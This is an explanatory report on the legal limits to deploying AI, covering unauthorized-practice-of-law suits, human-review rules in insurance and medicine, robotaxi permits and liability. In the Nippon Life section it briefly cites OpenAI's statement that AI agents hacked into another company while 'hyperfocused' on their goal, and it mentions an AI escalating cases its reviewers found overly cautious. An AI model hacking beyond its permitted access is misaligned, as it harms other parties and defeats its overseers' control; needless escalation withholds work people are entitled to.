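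But Nippon Life may have chosen the wrong law. It sued under an Illinois statute from the 1800s that forbids any unlicensed "person" to practice law. Kalish points out that the state's 1917 ban on corporations practicing law more obviously fits OpenAI, and that the insurer did not invoke it. If OpenAI wins because the older statute does not cover companies, another plaintiff could sue under the 1917 ban.

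The interference claim also has a weakness, because it is hard to show that ChatGPT gave Dela Torre the idea of challenging the settlement. By Nippon Life's own account, she had already told her lawyer that she wanted to challenge it when she consulted the chatbot. To prove intent, Nippon Life has cited OpenAI's statement that AI agents that hacked into another company were "hyperfocused" on their goal, which is weak evidence of what ChatGPT or OpenAI intended in a conversation about an insurance settlement. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the case is really about product liability.

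The case was still pending on October 9, 2026, when Kalish wrote about it, with no reported ruling on OpenAI's motion to dismiss.

### Punishing the sales pitch

A regulator can also act against a legal chatbot without deciding whether it practices law. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay, a subscription service that called itself "the world's first robot lawyer," of deceiving its customers. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its product performed as well as a lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check its legal features. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The commissioners unanimously approved the final order in January 2025. It forbids the company to advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

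Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the settlement with DoNotPay but declined to endorse the State Bar of California's claim that the company had engaged in the unauthorized practice of law. He doubted that "aggressive enforcement of lawyers' monopoly on legal services" would serve the public if a company built a system that gave accurate legal advice, or honestly advertised a less capable one. Ferguson became the commission's chairman in January 2025.

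Like Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI, the order depends on what a company told its customers, not on how good the advice is. MillerKing, a law firm, also sued DoNotPay, but the court dismissed the case for lack of standing because the firm had not shown the kind of injury that would let it sue. Nippon Life can cite its legal bills as an injury.

### Is advice protected speech?

Giving advice consists of speaking or writing, so a licensing rule that forbids it may violate the First Amendment. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with weaker protection. It also said that states may regulate professional conduct even when this incidentally restricts speech. Most of the argument since then has been about whether a given rule regulates speech or conduct.

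States have done fairly well in the appeals courts. The North Carolina drone operator accused of unlicensed surveying argued that making and selling maps was speech. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2024, holding that the licensing rule mainly regulated conduct. In New York, the nonprofit Upsolve wanted to train nonlawyer volunteers to advise people sued over debts. A judge blocked the state from enforcing its UPL law against the program in 2022, but an appeals court set that order aside in 2025 and told the judge to apply a test more favorable to the state.

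Upsolve's case is the closer precedent for AI because it concerned individual legal advice. An AI company would also face the question of whether the Constitution protects machine-generated text in the same way as a volunteer's advice.

### How states have responded

In January 1999 a federal judge in Dallas banned the sale in Texas of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that asked users questions and assembled wills, leases and other documents from their answers. The judge held that the program went beyond publishing blank forms and amounted to practicing law. The legislature then changed the statute, and an appeals court lifted the ban in June.

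The amended statute excludes computer software from the practice of law if the product clearly states that it is "not a substitute for the advice of an attorney." It does not require a lawyer's involvement. The law is 27 years old, although the Utah Supreme Court working group calls it recent. The legislature had boxed software in mind, but the wording seems broad enough to cover a chatbot. The episode also suggests that the monopoly can be politically fragile when a court enforces it against a popular consumer product, though other legislatures might react differently.

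Utah tried supervision first, when its Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox for legal services in August 2020. The sandbox, which is separate from the state program that later approved medical AI, relaxed both the rules against unauthorized practice of law and the ban on non-lawyer investment. The court authorized one service with little or no lawyer involvement, but the company never launched it and later withdrew. The court also authorized three services that combined software with some work by lawyers, one of which has since left.

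The working group's main explanation is timing, because no commercially significant language model was available to the public in 2020. But the sandbox also had only two full-time employees for most of its existence, reviews could take a long time, and changing rules put investors off. Companies could also operate without it. SixFifty, an early applicant, sells its legal software outside the sandbox with a notice that the service is not legal advice. A company has little reason to submit to audits if a disclaimer protects it well enough. Consumers made few complaints about the participating services, but the court collected too little data to conclude much from this.

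In September 2025, Colorado's Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel left the definition of the practice of law unchanged but adopted a three-year policy of not prosecuting legal technology companies that meet certain conditions. These include supervision or quality checks by lawyers, a clear statement that the provider is not a lawyer, and openness about privacy. The policy excludes matters involving incarceration, safety or custody. According to Berman's *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law*, it is meant for people without lawyers, such as tenants in disputes with landlords. IAALS, a legal-reform institute at the University of Denver, has published a toolkit, *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies*, for other states considering similar policies.

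A prosecutor's promise protects a company less than the Texas statute does, because the prosecutor's office can decide not to bring its own cases but cannot stop a private plaintiff like Nippon Life from suing. Colorado also requires a lawyer's oversight, which adds a cost that Texas does not impose but keeps some check on the quality of the advice.

Utah's working group now leans toward the Texas approach. Its draft of August 26, 2026 would exempt legal technology, including AI, if users see conspicuous notices that it is not an attorney, that what they tell it is not confidential, and that it can make mistakes. People could still sue over harm on other grounds. The draft leaves open whether to also require lawyer involvement, as in Colorado, and it still has to go through public comment.

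Disclaimers give consumers little protection. A tenant who faces eviction and can't afford a lawyer learns little from a notice that the chatbot is no substitute for one. Critics also object to companies that say they provide only legal information when their products apply the law to a customer's facts. The main argument for the exemption is that people already use these tools, and the current rule neither stops them nor makes the tools safer.

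New York legislators are considering the opposite course, a bill that would hold a chatbot's owner liable for advice that an unlicensed person could not lawfully give. Owners could not avoid liability by telling users that they are talking to a machine. The bill had not passed when Utah's working group described it in August. Sateesh Nori, who works on legal services in New York, told the group that the bill could shut down two of his organization's tools, one for tenants who need repairs and one for recovering security deposits. The New York City Bar has drafted a proposal closer to the Texas law.

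### England reserves fewer acts

In England and Wales, an unlicensed person or company may give legal advice for money. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves only six kinds of work, including conducting litigation, appearing in court and preparing certain property documents. Neither the demand letter about the carpet nor the advice behind it would need a licence there. People who are not lawyers may also own law firms, if a regulator approves.

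Utah's working group considered regulating by activity but rejected it because it thought the technology was changing too quickly for a reliable list. That objection is stronger against a list of permitted AI tools than against England's system, which names a few legal acts and applies regardless of the technology used.

The rules on reserved activities still restrict software that takes a case through the courts. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors and their firms, announced that it had authorized Garfield, a law firm that provides its services through an AI system. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The system must get the client's approval before each step, and it may not propose case law, an area where the regulator saw a high risk of invented citations. The firm, not the software, is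 authorized, and named solicitors remain accountable for what the system produces.

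## Rules that require a human to review, sign or be present

Many other laws let machines work on terms like Garfield's. A human-review requirement is a rule that a person must check, decide, sign or be present even when a machine does the work. Unlike a licensing law, it usually lets the machine do nearly all of that work. The review takes up the person's time, and it may make the work safer or add only a signature.

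### Insurance denials

Health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. In a survey of 93 insurers cited in KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), 84 percent used AI or machine learning for work that included such reviews.

In 2024 California passed one of the stricter laws, which bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity (AGORA, *California SB 1120*, 2024). A licensed doctor or other qualified health professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the circumstances of the case. A denial notice to the provider must include the reviewer's name and direct telephone number.

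Seven more states passed laws on AI in health insurance in 2026: Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington. According to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026), Iowa lets an algorithm do the initial review but not be the sole basis for a denial. Colorado requires a qualified professional to review any denial based on medical necessity. Illinois will require a person to make or review each decision to "downcode" a doctor's bill, which means paying it at a lower rate than the doctor claimed, from 2028.

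Several of these laws restrict refusals by software but not approvals, so an insurer that approves most requests could automate most of its decisions and still comply.

Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each medical-necessity denial, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. The requirement took effect in July 2026. An early version of the bill would have barred AI from denying any claim that required medical judgment. The enacted version lets software do all the preparation, but a regulator will find it harder to prove that a director failed to think independently than that a computer issued a denial.

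Many patients also have health plans that state laws don't cover. Large employers often pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to process them. Federal law generally exempts these "self-insured" plans from state insurance rules, and KFF notes that most workers with employer coverage are in one.

### Trains, cockpits and company accounts

*Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (eCFR, 2024) requires two-person crews on US trains, with exceptions. Smaller railroads can start one-person operations by notifying the Federal Railroad Administration, if the trains don't carry certain hazardous materials. The largest railroads need the agency's approval and must show that one person would be "as safe or safer" than two.

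The evidence for the two-person train crew rule is thin. Crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the Eleventh Circuit's opinion in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed a two-person minimum in 2016 but withdrew it in 2019 because accident data did not establish that one-person crews were less safe. Another court struck down the withdrawal in 2021, and the FRA adopted the present rule in 2024.

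Supporters of two-person train crews cite two accidents from 2013. An oil train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, and the fires and explosions killed 47 people. Later that year, a larger crew helped contain an oil fire after a collision near Casselton, North Dakota. Two accidents can't show how much a second person reduces the risk, and such accidents are so rare that several years of safe one-person operation wouldn't show much either.

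The Eleventh Circuit upheld the Federal Railroad Administration's (FRA) two-person crew rule in August 2026 by two votes to one. The judges considered whether the agency had acted reasonably, not whether they would have chosen the same policy. The National Taxpayers Union still objects, in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1*, that no substantial data show a need for two people. The railroads had also complained about labor costs. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the court discounted those costs partly because the FRA might approve one-person crews.

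Section 121.385 of the US federal aviation regulations requires airlines to fly with at least two pilots. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify its annual and quarterly reports. This requirement does not prohibit an AI from drafting the whole report, but the officers can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one.

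### Two European rules

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as refusing them a loan. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, the law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the result.

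Having a human nominally review a decision does not necessarily satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a German credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it.

The European Commission has proposed loosening the article. EDRi (2026), a digital-rights group, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft from the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Governments were still negotiating the wider package in May 2026.

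Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that supplies such a system must enable its overseers to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The rule does not require a person to approve every output, but it is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

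These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products.

### How much time a reviewer costs

Suppose that a doctor takes five minutes to renew a prescription and two minutes to check a renewal prepared by an AI. Both times are assumptions. The AI passes 28 percent of requests to the doctor, as Doctronic's did in Utah, and these still take five minutes each. If *s* is the share of the AI's own renewals that the doctor checks, then:

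speed-up = 5 ÷ (0.28 × 5 + 0.72 × *s* × 2)

The doctor's average time per request is in parentheses. The table also shows that escalations would fall to about 19 percent if the AI stopped making the ones that Doctronic's reviewers considered overly cautious.

| Share of AI renewals checked | Speed-up with 28% escalated | Speed-up with 19% escalated |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.8 times | 1.9 times |
| One in ten | 3.2 times | 4.4 times |
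| None | 3.6 times | 5.2 times |

When the doctor checks everything, the checks and the escalated cases take about the same amount of time, so cutting the checks to one in ten helps a lot. Escalations then become the main limit on the speed-up. Abolishing the remaining checks would raise it only from 3.2 to 3.6, while eliminating the needless escalations would raise it to 4.4. A company in this position would gain more from software that better identifies which cases need a doctor than from persuading the state to end human review.

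### Breast screening in Sweden

A Swedish trial measured how much AI reduced radiologists' work in breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk, then one radiologist read most of the scans and two read the riskiest.

Interim results showed a 44 percent cut in reading work, a speed-up of about 1.8 times, according to the medical news site ecancer (2026). The saving could not exceed 50 percent, however good the software was, because the design still required one radiologist to read every scan.

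*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) found that radiologists using AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it. False alarms were no more common with AI. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common, though that difference could be due to chance.

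The trial is good evidence that AI can replace most second readings, but it had no AI-only group, so it does not show whether the remaining radiologist can also be removed.

### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

A reviewer can catch an error only by disagreeing with the machine, and people are often bad at this. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who classified 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, the radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only about 20 percent of the time, and the most experienced about 45 percent. This was a laboratory task, but it tested the skill that human-review rules depend on.

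People can also rely too little on algorithms, and a reviewer who overrules correct answers can cancel out the benefit of catching wrong ones. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) cites studies in which people made this mistake and others in which they accepted flawed output.

Suppose an AI is wrong in 2 percent of cases, and a reviewer corrects half its errors but makes 1 percent of its correct answers wrong. The reviewer removes errors in 1 percent of all cases and adds them in 0.98 percent, so review barely lowers the error rate. If the AI improves until it is wrong in 1 percent of cases and the reviewer stays the same, review raises the error rate from 1 percent to about 1.5 percent. A human-review rule that made sense for an early system can therefore do harm once the system improves.

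Rules that apply only to denials partly avoid this problem. If the reviewer can only turn a denial into an approval, a mistaken override costs the insurer money but does not deprive the patient of care.

Insurance also offers the clearest example of review in name only. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a large US insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna says its claims-denial process "is not powered by AI," according to KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*. But a doctor who spends a second on a claim adds little to the decision, whether the software behind it is AI or a simple list of rules.

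Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that most of the state laws on AI in insurance he has seen require a human to sign off on the software's decision without specifying how much review is enough, and that people tend to grow lazy and approve whatever the computer suggests. Washington's law does more to prevent this. According to the National Law Review, it requires the reviewer to evaluate the specific clinical issues and lists what the reviewer must examine.

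Older laws can also apply to bulk decisions. KFF describes a case in which the US Department of Labor accused a company that administers employer health plans of automatically denying claims in bulk, without assessing each patient's medical need. The company agreed to a settlement that created a fund to compensate patients.

Regulators could test reviewers more directly by slipping cases with known errors into their work and counting how many they catch. Overturn rates alone are ambiguous, because a reviewer who never overturns a denial may be inattentive or may be supervising accurate software.

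### Keeping a person when the machine is more accurate

One argument for human review, whether or not it improves accuracy, is that a named reviewer gives a patient's doctor someone to call and a regulator someone to discipline. Yu and Talwalkar interviewed 16 people who work in or study medicine, law, journalism or the public sector. One, from the legal field, pointed out that a defense lawyer can cross-examine an expert who predicts that a defendant will reoffend, but not a risk score. This argument is strong only if the reviewer has enough time and authority to change the result, because otherwise the rule mostly provides someone to blame.

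People want to be able to appeal to a human, but an appeal does not require a human to make the first decision. Under the GDPR's contract and consent exceptions, a machine may decide first and a person steps in on request. This takes much less human work than reviewing every decision, but it protects only those who know they can object and have time to do so. A patient who needs treatment this week may be better off if a person checks a denial before it goes out.

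Rare failures are a reason to keep some review even of software that is usually right. A faulty update can cause the same mistake in thousands of cases before anyone notices. Checking a sample takes little work and is likely to catch common faults, but it can easily miss rare ones. If an AI issues 1,000 renewals a month and ten are dangerous, a random check of one in ten has about a 65 percent chance of including at least one dangerous renewal. If only one is dangerous, the chance is 10 percent, and the reviewer still has to recognize it.

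Sampling cannot help in an emergency that is already under way, so the law requires a second person on a train or in a cockpit. That person may have almost nothing to do for years and then have to act within seconds. Companies testing driverless cars asked the same of their safety drivers.

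## Permission to run driverless vehicles

A US company may need approval from a federal agency, one or two state agencies and sometimes a city before it can remove the safety driver and charge for rides. Federal rules cover how the vehicle is built, and states decide whether it may operate without a human driver and carry paying passengers. There is no federal standard yet for how well the software drives.

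### Federal standards written for human drivers

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set requirements for parts such as brakes, mirrors and windshield wipers. Each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles comply and does not need NHTSA's approval before selling them. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and order a recall.

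Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has little trouble with this system. Its cars have steering wheels and pedals, so they can meet the standards even when the driver's seat is empty. Amazon's Zoox faced an extra requirement because of its vehicle's design, not because of how well its software drives. The boxy vehicle has four inward-facing seats and no manual controls, so it needed a federal approval that Waymo's current fleet does not, as Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* explains.

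NHTSA can exempt vehicles that do not comply with federal safety standards. A demonstration exemption lets a company run them on public roads but not charge for rides. For years, only imported vehicles qualified for one. From 2016 through 2024, NHTSA exempted 347 automated vehicles for 295 projects in 31 states, and most of the projects were very small. To charge fares, a company needs an exemption under Part 555 of the agency's regulations, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. According to the law firm Covington (2026), NHTSA must generally find that such an exemption is in the public interest and that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that complies.

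Zoox applied for an exemption in September 2025. Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the American Foundation for the Blind supported the application, while organized labor criticized it. On July 30, 2026, NHTSA announced that Zoox could deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years (*Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*). NHTSA's formal notice (2026) exempts the vehicle from parts of eight standards, including those for wipers, rear visibility and brakes. Zoox must operate within authorizations that the agency can expand as the technology matures. This gives NHTSA more advance control over Zoox than it has over Waymo, whose cars needed no exemption.

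ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that Amazon hopes eventually to build as many as 10,000 robotaxis a year. That is four times what the exemption allows, so the cap could soon limit production.

### Tesla certifies itself

Tesla took a different route by certifying that its Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, met all applicable federal standards (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs on September 3, 2026, and NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), investigators will examine the data behind the certification and how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards do not apply to such a car.

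If rules about a driver's controls do not apply to a car without a driver, its manufacturer needs no exemption and is not bound by the 2,500-vehicle cap. NHTSA seems to read the rules more strictly. In June it proposed dropping the requirement for a hand- or foot-operated brake control in vehicles that no human will ever drive, which it would hardly need to do if the requirement did not apply to them. It also investigated Zoox, which tried to certify its own vehicle in 2022. NHTSA opened that investigation in 2023 and closed it in 2025, when it gave Zoox a demonstration exemption.

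The brake proposal is one of several. Others would exempt vehicles without manual controls from rules on displaying the selected gear and on wiping and defrosting the windshield. Another would change where manufacturers put the tire-information label, because the current rule requires it on the "driver's side." The agency also plans to revise its standards for mirrors, lights and displays, after which individual exemptions may no longer be necessary.

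At the end of July these changes were still proposals or plans, but NHTSA had made exemptions easier to get. US-built vehicles could now qualify for demonstration exemptions, and the agency had announced an interim rule allowing commercial exemptions for vehicles that a company had already built.

### One clause can block a whole service

New York's traffic law requires anyone operating a motor vehicle to keep at least one hand on the steering mechanism while the vehicle is moving. A robotaxi cannot comply, however good its software is. The clause doesn't let a company qualify by passing a safety test instead, so Waymo needs the legislature to amend it or create an exception.

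New York State allowed supervised testing, and Waymo ran an eight-car pilot in New York City with a specialist behind each wheel. The pilot ended on March 31, 2026. By then the governor had withdrawn a proposal to allow robotaxis elsewhere in the state.

Federal trucking rules contain a similar obstacle. When a truck stops on the roadside, its driver must set out warning devices, such as reflective triangles. A driverless truck has nobody to place them. Aurora, which develops such trucks, asked to use warning lights on the cab instead. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking, refused under the Biden administration, and Aurora sued.

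Aurora dropped the lawsuit in October 2025. In January 2026 the agency granted a temporary waiver that other operators could also use, and it later extended the waiver to July 9. It also asked for public comments on a five-year exemption, Covington reports. The triangle rule was as awkward for driverless trucks as New York's steering rule is for robotaxis, but a federal agency could waive it without new legislation.

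### The bills in Congress

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would direct NHTSA to write safety rules for automated driving and would let manufacturers leave out manual controls. It passed a House subcommittee in February by 12 votes to 11. A separate draft would raise the cap on exemptions from 2,500 vehicles a year to 90,000.

A framework for automated trucks and buses did much better. On May 22 the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee approved it 62 to 2 as part of the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion transportation bill. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes the framework's terms. Despite the paper's title, the vote was in committee, not the full House. The vote also covered roads, bridges and transit, so it is a poor measure of how many members support driverless trucks.

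The bill would require a manufacturer to show, through a documented "safety case", that its vehicle performs at least as safely as one with a human driver. The Department of Transportation would have two years to develop the standard. A person would still have to ride in school buses and in trucks carrying certain hazardous materials. Time that remote staff spend monitoring a truck would count as driving time under the limits on drivers' hours. The bill would also confirm that existing federal preemption of state truck-safety laws extends to automated trucks.

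Davis (2026) wrote in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* that the full House had not debated or voted on the bill by November 6 and was unlikely to do so before the new Congress begins in January. Obando (2026) reported in *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11* that Congress had meanwhile extended the existing transportation programs to December 11.

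The SELF DRIVE Act was in a weaker position, with no bipartisan agreement in its own committee in June. The committee's leaders hoped to attach it to the same transportation package. Bills that have not become law lapse when a Congress ends, but the trucking framework has a fair chance of returning because Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the transportation committee from January, wants to use the BUILD Act as a starting point. Davis, who writes for an advocacy group that dislikes the BUILD Act, wants the committee to start again.

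### Strict permits and easy ones

A company with federal approval may still need further approval to carry passengers. Zoox had offered free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco since 2025, but even with its federal exemption it needed state and local approval to charge for them. AutoTechInsight's *Zoox starts paid Las Vegas robo-taxi rides on Aug. 10 after exemption* gives a start date for paid rides in Las Vegas less than two weeks after the federal decision.

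California has one of the more demanding systems. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and deploying vehicles to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, then decides whether a company may carry passengers and whether it may charge them, so a company with all three permits may still be unable to charge fares.

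Texas requires much less. State law prevents cities from making their own rules for automated vehicles. A 2025 law added a state authorization for driverless commercial services, but a company obtains it largely by certifying that its vehicles can obey traffic laws, are insured and can stop safely if the system fails. Waymo opened in Houston, Dallas and San Antonio in February 2026. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that it added Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, bringing its total to 14 cities.

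Waymo does not publish its fleet sizes, but the blog post *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces estimates from Bloomberg. The table groups these by state to show whether most of the cars are in the permissive states. It leaves out cities with only a few dozen cars.

| State | Cities counted | Estimated Waymo vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| California | San Francisco, Los Angeles | More than 2,100 |
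| Arizona | Phoenix | More than 500 |
| Texas | Austin, Dallas, Houston | About 450 |
| Florida | Miami, Orlando | About 250 |
| Georgia | Atlanta | More than 200 |
| Tennessee | Nashville | More than 100 |

California has nearly 60 percent of these vehicles, partly because Waymo is based there and started early, and because San Francisco and Los Angeles are large markets. The state's permit requirements may have delayed Waymo, but they gave it a series of steps it could complete, and it still built its biggest fleets there. New York has no such steps for a company that wants to remove the driver.

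Ridership is less certain. Waymo reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in February 2026. The title of Herger's post raises the possibility of 4 million a month by September, or about 920,000 a week. A fleet of roughly 3,600 vehicles would have to average about 37 trips per vehicle a day to reach that figure. That seems like a lot, so either the fleet is larger than these estimates or the ride figure is too high.

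### How Cruise lost its permits

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected that stalled robotaxis were blocking traffic and getting in the way of firefighters. Cruise lost its permission within three months.

On October 2 a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. Its software then tried to pull the car over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

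The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. It found the vehicles unsafe for the public and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. The department said the video Cruise first showed officials ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but in 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

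California's decision applied only in that state, but two days later Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country, including in Texas and Arizona. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. California had punished Cruise for a crash and for its conduct afterwards, but it had not banned driverless cars, and Waymo kept its permits there throughout.

### Crash rates and regulators' decisions

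Waymo's safety record is now long enough to compare with that of human drivers for most kinds of injury. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Waymo, compared its crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 percent fewer that caused serious injury or death. The company later extended the comparison to 127 million miles, through September 2025, and reported about 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes.

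Waymo did the analysis itself, and comparisons like this depend on the human benchmark. Police records miss many minor crashes, so researchers have to estimate how many went unreported. Waymo also chooses where and when its cars operate. These problems could change the percentages, but they are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Waymo's 127 million miles are too few to show whether it prevents fatal crashes. At the national average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, one would expect only one or two deaths over that distance.

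This evidence has had little visible effect on the decisions described here. NHTSA found that Zoox's vehicle offered at least equal overall safety, but the exemption concerned equipment such as wipers and mirrors. In its brake proposal, the agency set aside whether the software brakes at the right moment, which it called "an independent question." In New York, a good crash record does not satisfy the steering rule, although it might help persuade legislators to change the rule.

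Bad crashes have had a more direct effect. Companies must report crashes involving automated vehicles to NHTSA, and in May 2026 such reports and video footage led the agency to investigate Avride, which was operating in Texas. Its cars had crashed when they changed lanes or failed to respond properly to other vehicles and to objects partly blocking the lane. *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that by July the Trump administration was working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, in response to mishaps.

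Regulators have some reason to act faster on crashes than on good safety statistics, because one crash can reveal a fault that every car in the fleet shares, as the Cruise crash did. But a regulator that looks only at crashes by driverless cars will overlook the injuries that people suffer because a safer service is not allowed to operate.

### Approving the driving itself

NHTSA has begun work on standards for the driving itself and is funding a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for them. A United Nations forum on vehicle rules approved a global regulation for automated driving on June 24, 2026, with US support. The regulation has no legal force in the United States unless NHTSA adopts it through its own rulemaking.

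Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The government must authorize a vehicle before it can legally drive itself, and a named company takes responsibility for how it drives. This system takes longer to set up than American self-certification. The government planned to have it fully working in the second half of 2027, with smaller pilots from 2026.

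In Britain, a driverless service that resembles a taxi also needs the consent of the authority that licenses taxis in the area. In London that is Transport for London, which could refuse a service even if the national government had approved the car.

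## Liability and insurance

British law specifies in advance which company is responsible for a driverless car. Most other AI systems have no such rule, so a firm that wants to use one has to guess whom a court would hold liable if the system hurt someone. No law forbids the firm from using the system, but the firm may decide that lawsuits could cost more than the software saves, or find that its insurer won't cover them.

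### Whom a victim can sue

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes someone harm. Malpractice is negligence by a professional, and courts judge it by what competent members of the profession would have done. Product liability makes a manufacturer or seller pay for harm from a defective product. In the United States, someone who claims that a product's design was defective usually has to show that a safer, practical design existed.

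If a hospital's software and its radiologist both miss a tumor on a scan, the patient could sue the radiologist for malpractice, the hospital for its employee's mistake or for choosing the software carelessly, and the developer for a defective design. The developer may have agreed by contract to reimburse the hospital, but that does not stop the patient from suing either of them. A legal expert told Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues that some vendors similarly offer to compensate law firms for a chatbot's errors, but that the lawyer remains solely responsible to the client.

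Malpractice law generally doesn't apply to AI engineers, because they don't belong to a licensed profession. Sharma, a law professor, proposes licensing them and treating basic errors in high-stakes systems as malpractice. Another scholar, Bryan Choi, doubts that a professional standard suits a field whose members don't yet agree on good practice. Sharma sees this lack of agreement as a reason to create the profession, which would then have to agree on a standard.

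American courts have not resolved whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against Character.AI go forward where they concerned the app's design, but the parties settled before trial.

### A useful system that nobody deploys

Suppose an AI saves a firm $10 each time it does a task in place of an employee, but once in 10,000 tasks it makes a serious error that causes a $200,000 loss. The expected loss is $200,000 ÷ 10,000, or $20 per task. A firm that had to pay for every error would be $10 worse off per task on average, so it wouldn't use the AI.

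Now suppose the employee makes the same error once in 5,000 tasks, an expected loss of $40 per task. The AI would save $10 of work and prevent $20 of harm, a gain to society of $30 per task. A firm that already pays for its employees' errors would receive the whole gain and switch. But a firm that would pay for the AI's errors and doesn't pay for human ones would save $10 of work and take on $20 of expected liability, so it wouldn't switch. This may happen because victims of human mistakes seldom sue, for example, or because courts excuse a careful person's honest mistake but treat the same mistake by software as a defect.

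| Cost per task | Employee | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of the work | $10 | $0 |
| Expected harm | $40 | $20 |
| Total cost to society | $50 | $20 |
| Cost to a firm that pays only for AI errors | $10 | $20 |

The firm would break even if the AI's error rate fell to 1 in 20,000, or if the firm had to pay for only half of the harm. Better software can therefore remove this obstacle, though it can't remove a licensing law. But a firm that pays for none of the harm has an incentive to use the AI even when the harm exceeds the savings. It would save $10 per task even if the AI erred once in 1,000 tasks and caused $200 of expected harm per task.

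Firms don't know how often a new AI system will lead to claims or how much those claims will cost, because the system has no claims history and nobody can predict what a jury will award. A single $200,000 loss could also bankrupt a small firm, even if the AI would save it money on average.

### Why a doctor may avoid a better tool

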